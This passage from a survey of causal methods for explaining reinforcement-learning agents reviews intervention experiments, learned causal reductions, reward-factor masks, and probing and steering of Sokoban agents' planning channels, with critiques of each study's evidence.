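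Another experiment tests memory. The agent sees a grass or sand tile at the start of a wide corridor and at the end must turn in the direction that tile indicates. An agent with recurrent memory and an agent without it both succeed at least 97% of the time. The analysts suspected that the agent without memory was using its position as a reminder, by walking along the wall on the correct side, so they pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along. The agent with memory still reached the correct end 99.6% of the time, but the agent without it did so in 10.7% of runs after one type of tile and 0.4% after the other.

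Déletang and colleagues say the hard part is thinking of the right hypotheses and experiments. In the first maze, it is easy to see that the floor might matter. They doubt that confounders will be so easy to spot in general, and they don't know how to automate the process.

### Settings that never occur

A serious objection to all these experiments is that the changed state may be one the agent would never encounter, so its response might reveal little about its normal behavior. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) raises this objection to saliency maps. Blurring part of a game screen produces an image the game could not have drawn, and the network's function "may not be well-defined" for such images.

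Atrey and colleagues propose changing the game's internal state and letting the game draw the resulting screen. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, saliency maps had suggested that an agent aims at tunnels through the wall of bricks. When the researchers moved the tunnel, the strong highlighting on the maps did not reliably move with it. They also surveyed 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps and found more direct experimental evidence for only three.

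But even a screen drawn by the game can differ from what the agent normally sees. In Amidar, a maze game, saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways, including starting it at 3,000 and counting down. The agent's rewards changed in all four cases, typically because it died early. This shows that the displayed score can affect the agent's actions, but not that the agent normally uses it to find its way, because an unfamiliar number might just disrupt the network.

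Wang and colleagues instead let the consequences of a change follow, so that the state stays valid. If X changed and D didn't, the two distances would no longer add up to the length of the road. Déletang and colleagues similarly advise choosing logically independent variables if the analyst wants to set any of them freely. Wang and colleagues' method works when the causal graph is right, but total effects don't help find causal confusion.

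Gajcin and Dusparic seek out unfamiliar states because a correlation that held in training may fail after deployment. I think this is the right way to find faults, provided the states could actually occur. Agent A would fail in a maze with a grass floor and the reward on the unusual side, and the environment's rules allow such a maze. A failure on a road whose two distances don't add up is no reason to worry, because that road will never exist.

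Even feasible interventions can be combined into a number that describes nothing real. In another DeepMind experiment, an agent needs a key only if a door is closed. It takes the key 99.8% of the time when the door is closed and 51.3% when it is open. To measure how the door affects success through the key, Déletang and colleagues combine these rates with the chance of success when they force the agent to take the key (0.979) or leave it (0.497). For an open door this gives

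0.513 × 0.979 + 0.487 × 0.497 = 0.744.

Yet the agent succeeds 99.5% of the time when the door is open. The 0.497 is low because it combines the agent's behavior at an open door with the consequences of leaving the key when the door is closed. The experiment shows that the agent responds to the door, but the drop in success would not happen in play.

The safest evidence about normal behavior comes from small changes to the input and from differences between features that arise naturally. In Pong, for instance, the opponent's paddle sometimes lags behind the ball, and an analyst could check which of the two the agent follows at those moments. If two features never differ in normal play, policies that use either one will act identically there, so the analyst would have to intervene on the network's activations to find out which one it uses on ordinary inputs.

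## Learning high-level variables that explain reward

Methods that start from a short list of named features need someone to supply that list, and some agents have no good one. An example is a simulated table tennis robot arm with four joints and eight air-powered muscles. At each step, its state holds four joint angles, four joint velocities, eight air pressures, and the position and velocity of the ball in three dimensions. Adding the eight muscle commands makes 30 numbers per step, or 4,500 over an episode of 150 steps. A graph with 4,500 nodes would be too large to read, even if all its arrows were correct. Choosing a few of the numbers by hand may not work either, because whether the robot returns a ball may depend on something like the timing of its swing, which is not one of the 4,500 numbers.

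An alternative is to learn the variables. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023) introduced a way to do this for scientific simulations in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*. In their example, outside forces act on masses joined by springs. Predicting the path of every mass takes a full simulation, but predicting only the final horizontal speed of the centre of mass takes just one number about the forces, the sum of their horizontal components over time. Their method, targeted causal reduction, searches for such a number, a high-level cause that accounts for how a chosen target responds to interventions. The original method handles only linear summaries. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* extends it to nonlinear ones and applies it to trained agents, with the return as the target.

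### Random shifts and two maps

The policy does not change. At each step t, it picks an action A_t, the program adds a small random shift δA_t, and the environment receives A_t + δA_t. The shifts serve the same purpose as the random push e on the cart. They are soft interventions, and the policy can react to their consequences at later steps.

The program repeats each sequence of shifts in 100 episodes with new random events to measure how the sequence changes the distribution of the return. The team used 100,000 sequences per agent, or 10 million episodes. For one of the pendulum policies described below, that is 2 billion steps, 2,000 times as many as its training took. This is only practical in a fast simulator. The effects of small shifts are hard to distinguish from noise, but large shifts change the behaviour under study, so the team chose the size at which returns begin to fall noticeably.

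The program then learns two maps. The map τ turns all the recorded states and actions of an episode, X, into one number, the high-level cause Z. The map ω turns the sequence of shifts, i, into the amount by which those shifts move Z. A deliberately simple model connects them to the return Y:

Z = W₁ + ω(i)

Y = αZ + W₀,

where α is a constant and W₁ and W₀ are independent, normally distributed noise terms.

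The training target is interventional consistency, meaning that the simple model should respond to interventions as the full system does. For any sequence of shifts, one can run the shifted episodes and summarise them with τ, or one can shift Z by ω(i) in the simple model. Training makes the two resulting distributions of Y and Z as similar as possible by minimising

L = E_i [ D( P_τ^(i)(Y, Z) ‖ P_H^(ω(i))(Y, Z) ) ].

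Here P_τ^(i) is the distribution from the episodes, P_H^(ω(i)) is the one from the simple model, D measures the mismatch between them, and E_i averages over the random shifts. Kekić and colleagues used an average, whereas some earlier work used the worst case, so a reduction can have a low loss and still be badly wrong about a few unusual shifts.

In practice, D compares only means, variances and covariances. A flexible τ can exploit this by producing a distribution of Z with several peaks, so the nonlinear method adds a penalty when Z isn't normally distributed.

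### What each map means

A small linear example shows how to read the maps. Suppose an episode has two actions, and the policy's second action partly undoes the first:

A₁ = U₁ + i₁

A₂ = -0.5A₁ + U₂ + i₂

Y = A₁ + 3A₂ + U₀.

Kekić and colleagues derive the exact solution for linear models with normal noise. In this case it is

Z = A₁ + 3A₂ and ω(i) = -0.5i₁ + 3i₂.

The coefficients in τ are direct effects on the return, and those in ω are total effects. Raising A₁ by 1 while holding A₂ fixed raises the return by 1. If the policy can respond, it chooses a smaller A₂, which lowers the return by 1.5, so the total effect is −0.5. A user who wants to know how to improve the agent's actions therefore needs the total effects in ω.

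The evidence for ω is also stronger than the evidence for τ. In the simple model, the average return under shifts i is αω(i) plus a constant. The shifts are random and independent of everything else, so fitting ω is much like running a regression on data from a randomised experiment. By contrast, fitting τ also uses differences that the program did not create, such as where each episode started.

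### When the learned cause is unique

If two very different maps fitted equally well, an explanation based on either one would be arbitrary. The nonlinear paper proves that this can't happen under certain conditions. Suppose an exact reduction exists, with no mismatch under any shift of any state or action. Then τ is unique, apart from its scale and an added constant, provided that:

- each variable is a function of its causes plus noise, and shifts add to it directly;
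- the noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards;
- the density of the noise in the states and actions has a Fourier transform that is never zero, as with normal noise;
- α is not zero.

The proof considers the difference between two maps that both fit. The two maps' averages must agree under every shift, so blurring their difference with the noise gives zero everywhere. If the noise's Fourier transform is never zero, the blurring can be undone, so the difference itself must be zero.

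The experiments on agents don't meet these conditions, because the program shifts actions but never states. Kekić and colleagues had already found that uniqueness can fail in the linear case when some of the candidate variables are never shifted. The cart illustrates the problem. Because of the equation for its next velocity, the expression

v' - v - 0.2p - 0.5a

is always zero. Adding any multiple of it to τ leaves every value of Z the same but changes the coefficients of position, velocity and push. Position could look important in one map and irrelevant in another, and no recorded episode would favour either. Training includes a penalty on large weights, which helps choose between such maps, but a map with small weights isn't more likely to be causally correct.

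The team also conjectures that if the shifts cover only part of the possible range and one map reaches zero loss, then infinitely many maps can.

### Maps that people can read

For agents, the team builds τ from separate functions, one for each feature j at each time step t:

τ(X) = Σ_j Σ_t g_jt(X_jt).

Each g_jt is a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels, which are bell-shaped curves spaced evenly over the feature's range. The pendulum maps use 128 kernels per feature and step, and the table-tennis maps use 32. Each feature gets one heatmap, with time on the horizontal axis, the feature's value on the vertical axis, and colour showing the contribution to Z. The map ω has the same form. Unlike a linear map, a heatmap can show that a middle value is best.

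This form is readable, but it doesn't let features interact. Whether the robot swings too early depends on where the ball is, but in this form a given joint angle at step 80 makes the same contribution wherever the ball is.

### Ten models with a known answer

The team first tested the method on ten randomly generated causal models, each with nine candidate causes and one target. The models came from a family in which an exact reduction exists and the target depends linearly on how far each candidate cause departs from the value its own causes predict. The loss fell almost to zero, and both learned maps converged to the true ones, as measured by the distance between each learned map and the true one after rescaling.

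This confirms that the training procedure can find the right answer under favourable conditions. An exact answer existed, the program shifted all nine variables, and it had 10 million shift vectors with 1,024 samples each. The maps were also large neural networks instead of sums of kernels. In smaller models with three low-level variables, recovery became less accurate as the shifts weakened relative to the noise, and the penalty for non-normal Z helped most when the shifts were weakest.

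### Two pendulums

In the pendulum task, the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to get it upright. The reward at each step is lower the further the pendulum is from upright, the faster it moves and the more torque the agent uses. The program shifts the torque during the first 75 of 200 steps and uses the total reward from the remaining steps as the target.

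For one policy, A, the heatmaps show that pendulums that start on the right and swing clockwise earn more reward than those that start on the left and swing counterclockwise. The simulator is symmetric and chooses starting angles uniformly, so the difference must come from the policy. To check the finding, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues compared average rewards by starting side. The slides for their conference presentation of *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (2026) list -28.01 for the right and -30.38 for the left, each with a margin of 0.04. The difference of about 8% is far more than chance would produce.

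This check is convincing because the starting side is random, so the comparison is itself an experiment. The reduction led to the check, but the check would work equally well without it. An ordinary regression of the return on the recorded states might have led to it too, since the program never shifted the starting angle. The team compared its method with the linear version, which missed the difference between the two directions.

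For the other policy, B, the map ω indicates that more negative torque would raise the return, particularly toward the end of the period in which the program shifts the torque. In the recorded motion, the policy often lets the upright pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then pushes it through a full turn to bring it back up. More negative torque at the top should prevent the fall. The linear version also identified this remedy. The recordings are good evidence of the fault, but testing the remedy directly would require adding negative torque whenever the pendulum starts to tip and measuring the return.

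### Missed balls

The table-tennis robot gets its reward at the end of the episode. If it hits the ball, the reward ranges from -0.2 to 1, depending on how close the ball lands to a target on the other side. If it misses, the reward is the negative of the smallest distance between the ball and the racket.

In the heatmap for the joint that swings the arm, high returns go with swinging back before the ball arrives and forward as it arrives, and low returns go with swinging forward too early. The heatmaps for the ball's position indicate that balls toward the outside edge of the table and balls that bounce closer to the net are harder. To check these findings about the ball, the team plotted where 400 missed balls passed the racket. More passed above it than below, and more on the outer side than the inner.

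The plot is consistent with the maps, but it shows the number of misses rather than the miss rate. If the ball gun sends more balls toward the outside, the robot may miss more on that side even if those balls are no harder to hit. The plot also doesn't test the finding about early swings. The team could test it by delaying early swings by a few steps and checking whether the robot hits more balls.

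The data preparation raises another concern. An episode typically ends between steps 90 and 100 if the robot hits the ball and between steps 125 and 135 if it misses, and the team fills the remaining steps up to 150 with zeros. At step 110, the record therefore usually contains zeros after a hit and other numbers after a miss. A map that uses this step can distinguish hits from misses, so the team could mistake a consequence of missing for a cause of the low reward. Using only the steps before contact would remove this risk.

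### One cause for several failures

Assuming that Z affects the return linearly isn't very restrictive by itself, because τ can first transform the features nonlinearly. The assumptions that Z and the noise are normal and that interventions only shift Z up or down are more restrictive. Under these assumptions, the return is normally distributed with the same variance for every sequence of shifts, and only its mean changes. The robot's returns can't be normally distributed, because they never exceed 1, and they probably form one cluster for hits and another for misses. This mismatch may barely affect the loss, because the loss compares only means, variances and covariances, and the penalty for non-normality applies to Z but not to the return.

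A shift can also help in some episodes and harm in others, since extra positive torque presumably helps only when the pendulum needs to swing in that direction. Because ω receives the shifts but not the state, it can only represent their average effect, which may be close to zero. For the same reason, it could indicate roughly when Policy B needed more negative torque, but not in which pendulum positions.

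Explaining reward with a single cause hides the most when a policy fails in several ways. Suppose the robot misses whenever it swings early or the ball is far out. The two problems occur independently, each in half of the episodes, and the return is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The table compares the actual returns with the best least-squares prediction that adds a separate contribution for each problem.

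| Early swing | Ball far out | Actual return | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1 | 0.75 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0.25 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| yes | yes | 0 | -0.25 |

Correcting an early swing is worth 1 when the ball is near and nothing when the ball is far out, but the prediction is 0.5 in both cases. The two middle rows also get the same value of Z, so Z doesn't distinguish a mistimed swing from a ball the robot couldn't reach. The heatmaps still show each feature's contribution, but the user has to separate the failures by hand.

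The linear method allows several independent causes but assigns each recorded variable to at most one of them, even though the angle of a joint at a given moment can matter for both the timing and the reach of a swing. The team says the nonlinear method could in principle have several causes too, but would need an extra penalty to keep them distinct.

### Factors tied to parts of the reward

In some tasks, the reward comes from several sources, which gives a natural way to divide up its causes. In the Atari game Gopher, a farmer protects carrots and earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) learn a separate set of factors for each part of the reward. A neural network encodes the screen, and one mask per part hides whatever is irrelevant to that part.

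Training imposes four constraints. Changing something irrelevant on the screen, such as the displayed score, should not change the encoding (invariance). The factors a mask keeps should be enough to predict its part of the reward (sufficiency). Each mask should keep as little as possible (sparsity), and different masks should share as little information as possible (orthogonality).

The method has two versions. R-Mask uses the masks to predict rewards, but the agent still chooses its actions from the full screen. The masks therefore indicate what the reward depends on, while the agent may be using something else. In Q-Mask, the agent estimates the value of each action from the masked factors alone. This limits what the agent can use, so the masks come closer to explaining its choices.

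Both versions train a new agent, whereas targeted causal reduction explains an existing one. Training the encoder to ignore the displayed score may protect the new agent from the kind of disruption Atrey and colleagues found in Amidar, but it can't show whether an existing agent is vulnerable to it.

Dividing the reward explains some choices even without the masks. In one Gopher state, the agent moves left without striking. The estimated future reward from hitting the gopher is 0.882 for moving left and 0.486 for moving left and striking, while the estimates for filling holes are 0.683 and 0.730. The agent's preference therefore comes from the estimated reward for hitting the gopher. The masks also show where the relevant objects are on the screen, although Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their readings of the masks are subjective.

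One test of R-Mask gave the agent the masked screen and counted how often the agent chose the same action as with the full screen. Another measured how much of the screen's encoding the masks kept, with and without the sparsity and orthogonality constraints.

| Game | Constraints | Same action | Share of encoding kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | with | 84.6% | 0.11 |
| Gopher | without | 79.9% | 0.49 |
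| Ms. Pac-Man | with | 65.8% | 0.44 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | without | 88.2% | 0.93 |

In Gopher, the constraints made the masks much smaller and slightly more faithful. In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks they produced led to a different action about a third of the time. Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to rewards that depend on each other, since Pac-Man can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill. Q-Mask did even worse in that game, where its masks kept only 0.03% of the encoding and its best score was 19.8, compared with 29.9 without the two constraints.

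The orthogonality scores are hard to use because higher values are better according to the results caption, but lower values are better according to the text. Some scores are also negative, which is impossible for a measure of overlap between masks.

The most informative test is a small grid world with a treasure worth 2 and a monster worth -2, because the correct masks are known. The treasure's mask should keep the coordinates of the agent and the treasure, and the monster's should keep those of the agent and the monster. Q-Mask averaged 0.51 and R-Mask 1.91 on a score where 0 is perfect and anything below 1 counts as effective. In the Atari games, by contrast, R-Mask's masks looked cleaner. Q-Mask may only work well with a few simple inputs, as Lu and colleagues suggest, but the result is also a reason not to judge masks by how sensible they look.

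R-Mask has a harder task because it learns from only the total reward, not its separate parts. In one state of the grid world, it predicted 2.29 from the treasure and -0.29 from the monster for a step onto the treasure, where the correct values are 2 and 0. The predictions still add up to the correct total, as they would if any constant were added to one part and subtracted from the other. This offset is harmless here, but learning from only the total also allows some of the monster's effect to end up in the treasure's part, and the treasure masks that R-Mask learned did keep some of the monster's coordinates.

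### Variables identified by what actions change

Actions can provide information that the total reward doesn't. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, learn state variables from images by comparing what follows each action with what follows when the agent does nothing. In their example, a lamp has one switch for power and another for colour. Pressing one switch changes one property and leaves the other as it would have been without the press, so comparing each press with doing nothing separates the two properties.

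They prove that such a method recovers the true variables, apart from their order and an invertible rescaling of each, under several conditions. The image must determine the underlying variables through a smooth, invertible function. At least one action must make each variable change differently from how it would on its own. In the learned solution, each action must affect at most one variable. In image versions of three small grid worlds, the method recovered the controllable variables more cleanly than the alternatives they tested.

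These variables describe what the agent can control, whether or not it affects the reward. The guarantee doesn't cover variables that affect the reward but that no action can change. In the irrigation task, these would include rain and solar radiation.

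## Changing the network's hidden state

A researcher can also intervene inside the agent's network, by changing its activations while it runs.

A network can hold information that it doesn't use, so observing its activations isn't enough to show what affects its behavior. Suppose a Pong agent has two hidden units that both equal the ball's height in every frame, but the output layer uses only the first. An observer can determine the ball's height from the second unit, but setting that unit to a different value has no effect on the paddle.

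### Probes, steering, patching and causal abstraction

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a named quantity from a network's activations. The researcher runs the agent, records the activation vector g at many steps together with the true value of the quantity, and fits a weight vector w_k for each possible value k. For new activations, the probe picks the k with the highest score,

l_k = w_k · g.

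A probe may be accurate because the network has computed the quantity, or because the probe itself computes it from something close to the raw input. Researchers therefore train another probe on the raw input and compare their accuracy.

Steering turns the probe's weights into an intervention. While the agent runs, the researcher replaces g with

g' = g + αw_k,

where α sets the strength, and lets the network continue. If the agent uses the quantity, and the probe has found the direction it uses, the agent should act as if the quantity had the value k.

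In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on a donor situation and stores its activations, then runs it on another situation and overwrites the activations at one location with the donor's. Any resulting change in the output must have come through that location. Ablation is a cruder version that overwrites activations with zeros or with an average over many runs, which removes information without replacing it with anything specific.

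Causal abstraction tests a small SCM of the whole computation. The researcher specifies the SCM and which activations correspond to each variable. For example, a researcher might hypothesize that an agent reading a stream of 0s and 1s remembers only whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The researcher patches that variable's activations from a run with an odd count into a run with an even one. The agent should then act as if the count were odd, however else the two streams differed. If such predictions hold for many pairs of runs and for every variable, the SCM meets the requirement of interventional consistency. A variable doesn't have to correspond to a single unit. *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites earlier work that found meaningful variables spread over many units.

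### Where the agent and the boxes will go next

The most detailed experiments of this kind on a model-free agent use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent that plays Sokoban well makes plans internally. Jenner and colleagues (2024) had earlier found signs of look-ahead in the chess network Leela, but Bush and colleagues note that this work did not investigate a wider capacity to plan.

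The agent's recurrent network has three layers. At each game step, the network runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before the agent acts. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, so the network's memory has the same layout as the puzzle.

The team trained probes for two concepts, each of which has a value for every square:

- the direction in which the agent will move when it next steps onto the square;
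- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Both concepts have five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Nobody can label the squares until the episode ends, because the labels depend on what the agent does later.

A probe for one square reads only that square's 32 numbers, so it has 5 × 32 = 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes that read the square's raw contents, though this is a weak baseline because one square's contents give little information about where a box will go. But a linear probe with 160 weights cannot search for a route itself, so the network must have done most of the planning. Adding the eight neighbouring squares' numbers barely improved the results, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

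The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly join into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow over successive ticks, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. When the team made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the extra 15 ticks made the arrows more accurate predictions of its later behaviour.

The team also built levels with a trap. The agent starts next to a box and a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing that box onto the target blocks the way to another box at the far end. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor had length 2 and three when it had length 14. We would expect this if a plan has to grow backward from the far end before the agent can detect the problem.

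### Steering the agent away from a shortcut

None of this shows that the agent uses the arrows, so Bush and colleagues built levels to test whether it does. Each level had a short route and a long route, and the agent normally takes the short one. The routes were for the agent itself in 200 levels and for a box in another 200. Each set of 200 was made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

At every step, the team added the vector for "never" to the network's memory of the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector to one square, pointing the agent or the box toward the long route, until the agent made that move. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, the team used vectors of similar length from probes with random weights. The table gives the success rates, averaged over five probes of each kind.

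| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors clearly did better, but random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. In layer 3, the five random success rates for the agent's route had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one rate was above two-thirds. So at least one set of random vectors sent the agent the long way in most levels. This may be because only two routes were available, so anything that disrupts the network's memory of the short one could make the agent choose the other.

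The most convincing comparison is therefore the box's route in layer 3, where the trained vectors worked about 20 times as often as the random ones. In layer 1, the difference for boxes was only 25 points, and the random rates had a standard deviation of 14.

These results are good evidence that the two concepts affect where the agent goes. They are weaker evidence of planning, which Bush and colleagues say requires the agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. An agent that simply avoids squares marked "never" and follows any arrow it stands on might also take the long route. But the team edited only one square of that route, and in their examples the probes found arrows along the rest of it after four steps, so the network must have added those arrows itself.

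The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from selected examples. In some, the agent drops a short route that would trap a box. When the team removed a wall partway through an episode to open a shorter route, the agent changed its plan in three of the five published examples and missed the shorter route in the other two.

The team also reports that training checkpoints from which the probes could read the concepts more accurately gained more from five steps of standing still. But many things improve during training, so this correlation adds little to the evidence from the interventions.

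### Channels that store moves

Probes find directions in the activations, but they don't show how the network updates them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the update rule in the weights of another network with the same design, trained for 2 billion steps. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. The team inspected all 96 channels by hand.

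They labelled 59 as path channels, which store future moves. For example, a high value at a square in a "push right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Twenty of the path channels are for boxes, ten are for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other channels, eight mark objects such as targets, eight hold the next action, and 21 had no pattern the team could identify.

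Some path channels are for the near future and others are for later. If two boxes will pass through the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the value for the later push until the earlier push is over. That value then moves into a short-term channel.

To test the labels, the researchers changed channels during 10,000 game steps and counted how often this made the agent switch to an action they had chosen.

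| What the team changed | Success |
|---|---|
| next-action channels, one value for the whole board | 99.7% |
| next-action channels, value at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| box path channels | 86.3% |
| agent path channels | 53.2% |
| probe directions for boxes | 82.5% |
| probe directions for the agent | 20.7% |

The first two rows are the least informative about planning. Those channels feed almost directly into the output, so changing them is close to choosing the action by hand. The agent's path channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the team included steps when it was pushing one.

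Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because a probe also puts weight on channels that only vary with the path channels. Suppose one channel drives the action and a second always has the same value but has no effect. A probe could split its weight equally between them. A steering vector of length 1 would then move the first channel by only 0.71, because it would also move the second. This may explain the large gap for the agent's moves. For boxes, the probes were nearly as good: the gap is less than four points, and each score has a margin of error of more than two points.

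In a separate experiment, the team removed the chosen channels' memory by setting their previous values to zero at each step and letting the network recompute them from the board. The rate of solved levels fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. To compare equal numbers of channels, the team also tried random sets of 37 path channels, and the rate still fell by 41.3%.

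The labels are approximate. Taufeeque and colleagues fitted each channel's values with a linear combination of what is on the board and where the agent and boxes will move. The correlation between the fitted and real values was 0.66 for the box channels, which accounts for about 44% of the variation, and 0.48 for channels that combine directions, or about 23%. They treat these figures as lower bounds because yes-or-no features can't capture how a value builds up over several ticks.

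### How one hidden variable updates another

The network updates its channels with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. A kernel can make a channel's value at one square depend on values at neighbouring squares, which is exactly what an arrow between hidden variables represents. Let r(x) be the value of a "push right" channel at square x, and d(x) the value of a "push down" channel. In simplified form, the update that Taufeeque and colleagues describe is

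r'(x) = f(a·r(left of x) + b·r(right of x) + c·d(above x) - e·d(x) + o(x)).

The first term extends a route forward, since a box pushed right from the square on the left arrives at x. The second extends it backward from the target. The third allows a turn, and its weight c is smaller than a, so routes go straight until something stops them. The fourth makes the two directions compete for the square. The last comes from the picture of the board and is positive near boxes and targets, where it starts new routes, and negative at obstacles.

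In a row of seven squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, the box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 6. The board term activates square 1, where the box is, and square 6, next to the target. If each tick extends the route by one square from each end, squares 2 and 5 become active after one tick and squares 3 and 4 after two, which completes the route. Extending it only forward from the box would take five ticks.

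The same kernels can undo a bad route. When a route runs into a wall, the board term makes the value at the route's last square negative, and the kernels spread that negative value back along it. An alternative route can then win the competition at an earlier square.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by changing the terms themselves:

- In a level with two equally good routes, they set the weights that make "down" and "right" compete to zero. Both routes then stayed active.
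- In a level where the network has to back out of a dead end, they forced the negative values at the wall to be positive. The network's plan then ran straight through the wall.
- They multiplied the kernels that extend routes by 1.4. The network, trained only on 10 × 10 boards, then solved a 40 × 40 level.

The account also explains why the agent prefers short routes. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but the values in the path channels do not fall as a route gets longer. The agent usually takes the shorter route because its two ends meet first, and the team used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

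This rule is the closest thing in the literature to a structural equation for an agent's hidden state. It comes from the network's own weights, and changing a term has the effect that the rule predicts, whereas a surrogate such as the graph in CausalXRL matches only what the agent does. The rule is still partial, because 21 channels are unlabelled and the others fit only roughly. The team found the same kernels and competition in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

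### What happens to a change after it enters

A recurrent network carries its hidden state from one step to the next, along with anything a researcher adds to it. Chen and Liu followed such a change in a recurrent world model that predicts how two discs move and collide in a square arena. Their study involves no policy or reward. In earlier work, they had found that a single added vector from a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 192-dimensional state could change a disc's predicted velocity and redirect the next 12 predictions.

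After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the change (measured by squared length) was still in the subspace where it entered, depending on the model.

For example, suppose the hidden state were just a position and a velocity, (p, v), and each step added v to p. If a researcher adds 1 to the velocity, the state changes by (0, 1). After three steps, the difference from the unmodified run is (3, 1), and only 1/(9 + 1) = 10% of its squared length is in the original direction. This is expected, since a faster object should end up farther away.

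To predict where the change goes, Chen and Liu use the model's derivatives. If J_k is the matrix of derivatives of the next hidden state with respect to the current one at step k, a small change δ_0 becomes approximately

δ_k ≈ J_(k-1) ... J_1 J_0 δ_0.

Moving the whole four-dimensional subspace forward in this way gives a new subspace at each step. These subspaces captured 87% to 98% of the change, both after one step and after 12. In most cases, restarting the model from its unpatched state plus the predicted change recovered over 85% of the original patch's improvement in the later predictions. A different recurrent design gave similar results.

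The approximation works well for following the change through the hidden state, but it can be inaccurate for calculating the size of the change's effect. When the team used derivatives at the original state to estimate how the full patch would alter the next eight predictions, the typical error ranged from 19% to more than 100% of the true effect.

A steering direction that works at one step may therefore be wrong a few steps later. Adding the same vector at every step probably works in the Sokoban experiments because each square keeps its own place in the network's memory. A robot's hidden state may have no such fixed layout.

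### When reward teaches the agent its state

The Sokoban agents developed a readable plan from reward alone, but other agents may not develop readable states. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested this with finite automata, machines with a short list of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. The agent sees every symbol but not the state. At each step, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the symbol; otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in one of its accepting states.

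In the parity task, the agent must make the number of 1s even. The last symbol determines whether it succeeds. An agent that knows the parity always succeeds if it chooses that symbol, and succeeds half the time if the environment chooses it. Each case has probability 0.5, so the best possible success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. An agent that doesn't know the parity has a success rate of 0.5, or 67% of the best.

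Allchin trained recurrent networks on 153 random automata. Of these, 103 were permutation automata, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Parity is an example, because a 1 switches odd and even and a 0 leaves both unchanged. Since no symbol erases the past, the agent has to keep track of it throughout. In an automaton that only records whether the last symbol was 0, each new symbol replaces whatever was stored before.

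Networks of the same design could learn to report the automaton's state when trained directly on the right answers. When the networks were trained by reward, a linear probe failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the 50 others. A probe failed if it achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. A nonlinear probe also failed on 103 of these 106 automata, so the states were probably not just stored in a form that a linear probe misses.

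Allchin tentatively suggests that random symbols hide the effect of early actions. In the parity task, a single random symbol after the agent's action makes odd and even equally likely, so the final reward contains no information about whether the action was good. If the agent controls each later step with probability c, and its later choices ignore the symbols in between, the learning signal for an action s steps earlier is at most proportional to c^s. With c = 0.5 and s = 10, c^s is about 0.001. The signal can exceed this limit if the agent reacts to later symbols, so the limit doesn't prove that learning is impossible.

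In most of these 106 failures, the agents had not learned the task. The agents typically earned about half of the best possible reward, and they averaged at least 85% on only two of the 106 automata. The failures are therefore rarely cases of an agent doing well without knowing the state.

A task where the probe succeeded provides more relevant evidence for causal claims. The agent had to make the sequence end in 101. Allchin changed the hidden state along the probe's direction and checked whether the agent switched to the appropriate action for the new state. Across five training runs, it did so in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for changes of the same size in random directions. In two of the five runs, the probe's direction worked no better than a random one, so those runs gave no evidence that the agent used the state, even though the probe could read it.

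The effect was more consistent in seven agents that Allchin had also trained to predict the state. These agents switched as expected in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random directions.

### Does the agent use it as described?

Even when an edit changes behaviour, the researcher may be wrong about what it changed. One reason is that the edited activations may be unlike any the network produces by itself. The same problem arises with impossible input states, but it is harder to detect with activations because nobody knows the rules for which activations are possible.

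The usual control is to add random vectors of the same length, which tests whether any change of that size would have the same effect. The Sokoban results show why it is useful to report how much the effects of these vectors vary. Patching from a real run is safer than adding a vector, although the patched part may still not fit the rest of the state. Taufeeque and colleagues reduced this mismatch in their memory experiment by letting the network recompute each channel from the board instead of leaving it at zero.

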